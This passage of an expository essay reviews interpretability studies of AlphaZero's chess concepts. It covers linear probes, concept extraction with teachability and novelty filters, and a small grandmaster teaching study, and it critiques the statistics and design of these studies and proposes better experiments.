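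As AlphaZero got stronger, its representation of threats at first matched Stockfish's more closely, then less closely. Similarly, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. In well-trained networks, probes for threats and material imbalance worked best at an early layer and much worse in later layers.

This resembles the final drop in Olah's curve, although the network's size never changed. But it affected only a few concepts, and there are explanations that don't require concepts alien to people. Later layers may discard information once they have used it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The network may also score the same features differently from Stockfish. That seems likely for material, because Stockfish's score includes adjustments for the position. A simpler measure, the difference in the number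 of pieces, became easier to read in later layers.

The team examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's search follows exchanges to the end, so its evaluation formula doesn't need to account for them, but AlphaZero's network has to anticipate some of what comes next. This difference lowers the probe's r², even though any beginner would understand what the network has detected.

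Because most scores level off after the tenth layer, the later layers must be choosing moves or computing something that wasn't on the team's list of concepts. To search without a list, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation to break each layer's activations into 36 patterns. Some early patterns were easy to understand, such as one that counts how many of the opponent's pieces can reach each square. Most patterns in later layers remain unexplained. They may represent concepts that people lack, but the team notes that 36 may be the wrong number of patterns, or that people might understand the later patterns if they could trace them back to earlier ones.

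### Extracting new concepts

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for the concepts that such a list would miss. They published a revised version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

To decide where in AlphaZero's network to look for concepts, the researchers ran positions from its games and from grandmasters' games through the network. They then compared the rank of the two sets of activations, meaning the number of independent directions needed to describe each set. The positions from AlphaZero's games had the higher rank in layer 19 and in a later layer that helps choose the move. Those positions had the lower rank at the input, so greater variety among them doesn't explain the difference.

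Rank is only a rough sign of new knowledge, because it gives a direction that hardly matters the same weight as an important one. A grandmaster may also know an idea that never comes up in a sample of grandmaster games.

To extract a concept, the researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with ones it rejected. They looked for a vector v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that gives the preferred continuation the higher score at every step t:

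v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations in the preferred and rejected continuations. Suppose they are (2, 5, 1) and (2, 3, 4) at some step. The vector (0, 1, 0) meets the condition because 5 is greater than 3, but (0, 0, −1) also meets it because −1 is greater than −4. One comparison isn't enough to tell which of the two explains AlphaZero's preference, so the team used several rejected continuations that branched off at different points.

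The team then filtered the vectors in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero, which did not yet know the concept, on positions that illustrate it. They kept the concept if this student improved on other positions of the same kind.
- **Novelty.** They kept a concept if the main directions in AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector better than the main directions in human games could.

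The teachability step removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the novelty step removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving less than 2% of the original set. Schut and colleagues link the first loss to the choice of a suitable student and don't describe the discarded concepts as unteachable, so the figure doesn't show that people can't learn 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts.

### A queen retreat

In one position that illustrates a surviving concept, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the weakly defended black king. Most strong players would capture on h5 with a rook and try to break through. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and begins to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

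According to Schut and colleagues, the plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage. It looks wrong, though, because it takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to prepare. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

Every part of this plan is familiar to chess players, but giving up a promising attack to carry it out is unusual. The researchers found that the new concepts often combine known ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of play. They suggest that people learn which ideas belong in which positions, and that these habits narrow the plans people consider. If that is right, these concepts are much closer to human ones than the word "alien" implies.

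### Teaching four grandmasters

Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. They first solved puzzles that each illustrated one of the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Nobody gave them a verbal explanation of the concepts, so they had to work them out from examples.

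| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| B | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| C | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| D | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

All four improved, but the numbers are small. Only the first grandmaster's gain would be hard to attribute to chance on its own. Taken together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards, a rise from 25% to 46%. If the answers are independent, the standard error of that difference is

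√(0.25 × 0.75/52 + 0.46 × 0.54/52) ≈ 0.09

so the gain of 21 points is about 2.3 standard errors. Luck alone probably doesn't account for it.

It is harder to tell what the grandmasters learned, because there was no control group. The final puzzles were different from the first ones and may have been easier. The players may also have improved with practice, or noticed that AlphaZero tends to avoid the natural move. A player who learned only to distrust the obvious attack would do better on the queen retreat without understanding the plan behind it. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood many of AlphaZero's plans, but a control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have been a much better test.

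### What share of the concepts people can learn

Even if all the improvement came from learning the concepts, the study shows only that people can learn some new concepts from a superhuman system. It can't show what share of the system's concepts people can learn, because the researchers had already removed those that didn't help an AI student. The student was also a poor stand-in for a person, because it had the same kind of network as its teacher, so it might learn things that no person could, and it couldn't benefit from a verbal explanation as a person might.

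To measure the share of concepts that people can't learn, researchers would have to pick concepts at random before filtering for teachability. They would first need to check that each concept affects AlphaZero's play, since failing to learn a meaningless vector isn't evidence of human limits. They would also need a fairly large sample. If people couldn't learn 10% of the concepts, a random sample of 30 would miss all of the unlearnable ones with probability 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. With a sample of ten, that probability would be about 0.35.

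A test of each concept would compare players who studied it with players who studied something else, using the same puzzles for both groups. The puzzles should include positions where the concept seems to apply but doesn't. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a suitable test, in which a model teaches someone a superhuman chess concept through examples and quizzes, and the person then predicts how the concept applies to new positions. Such a test would distinguish understanding a concept from guessing AlphaZero's move.

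Researchers would also have to vary how long people study and how they are taught. Someone who fails after an hour of examples might succeed after a month with a good coach, so no experiment can prove that a concept is unteachable. An experiment could measure how much effort each concept takes to learn, which is closer to what Olah imagined, concepts that become steadily harder to learn. Repeating the measurements with concepts from weaker and stronger versions of AlphaZero would show whether the effort rises with playing strength.

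Newer chess studies address parts of this problem, though none of the following repeats the grandmaster experiment. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the Stockfish concepts to Leela Chess Zero, another neural chess engine. It measures how the moves favoured by each layer would change the value of each concept, which shows more about what the layer's choices promote than a probe can.

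*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut's team used only standard chess. It studies a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. The model drops close to amateur level at Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. A concept that seems general in standard chess may therefore depend on familiar arrangements of pieces, so a test of whether people have learned it should include unfamiliar arrangements.

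Verbal explanations might make more concepts teachable, but language models cannot yet produce them reliably. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) scored models' explanations of chess moves by how well the ideas carried over to new positions. Even leading models did poorly, often describing surface details of the board. Their method, BinProp, has a model look for properties that appear after one move but not after another, and it nearly tripled the average score. BinProp does not examine the engine's network, so an explanation that generalises well could still differ from how the engine chose the move.
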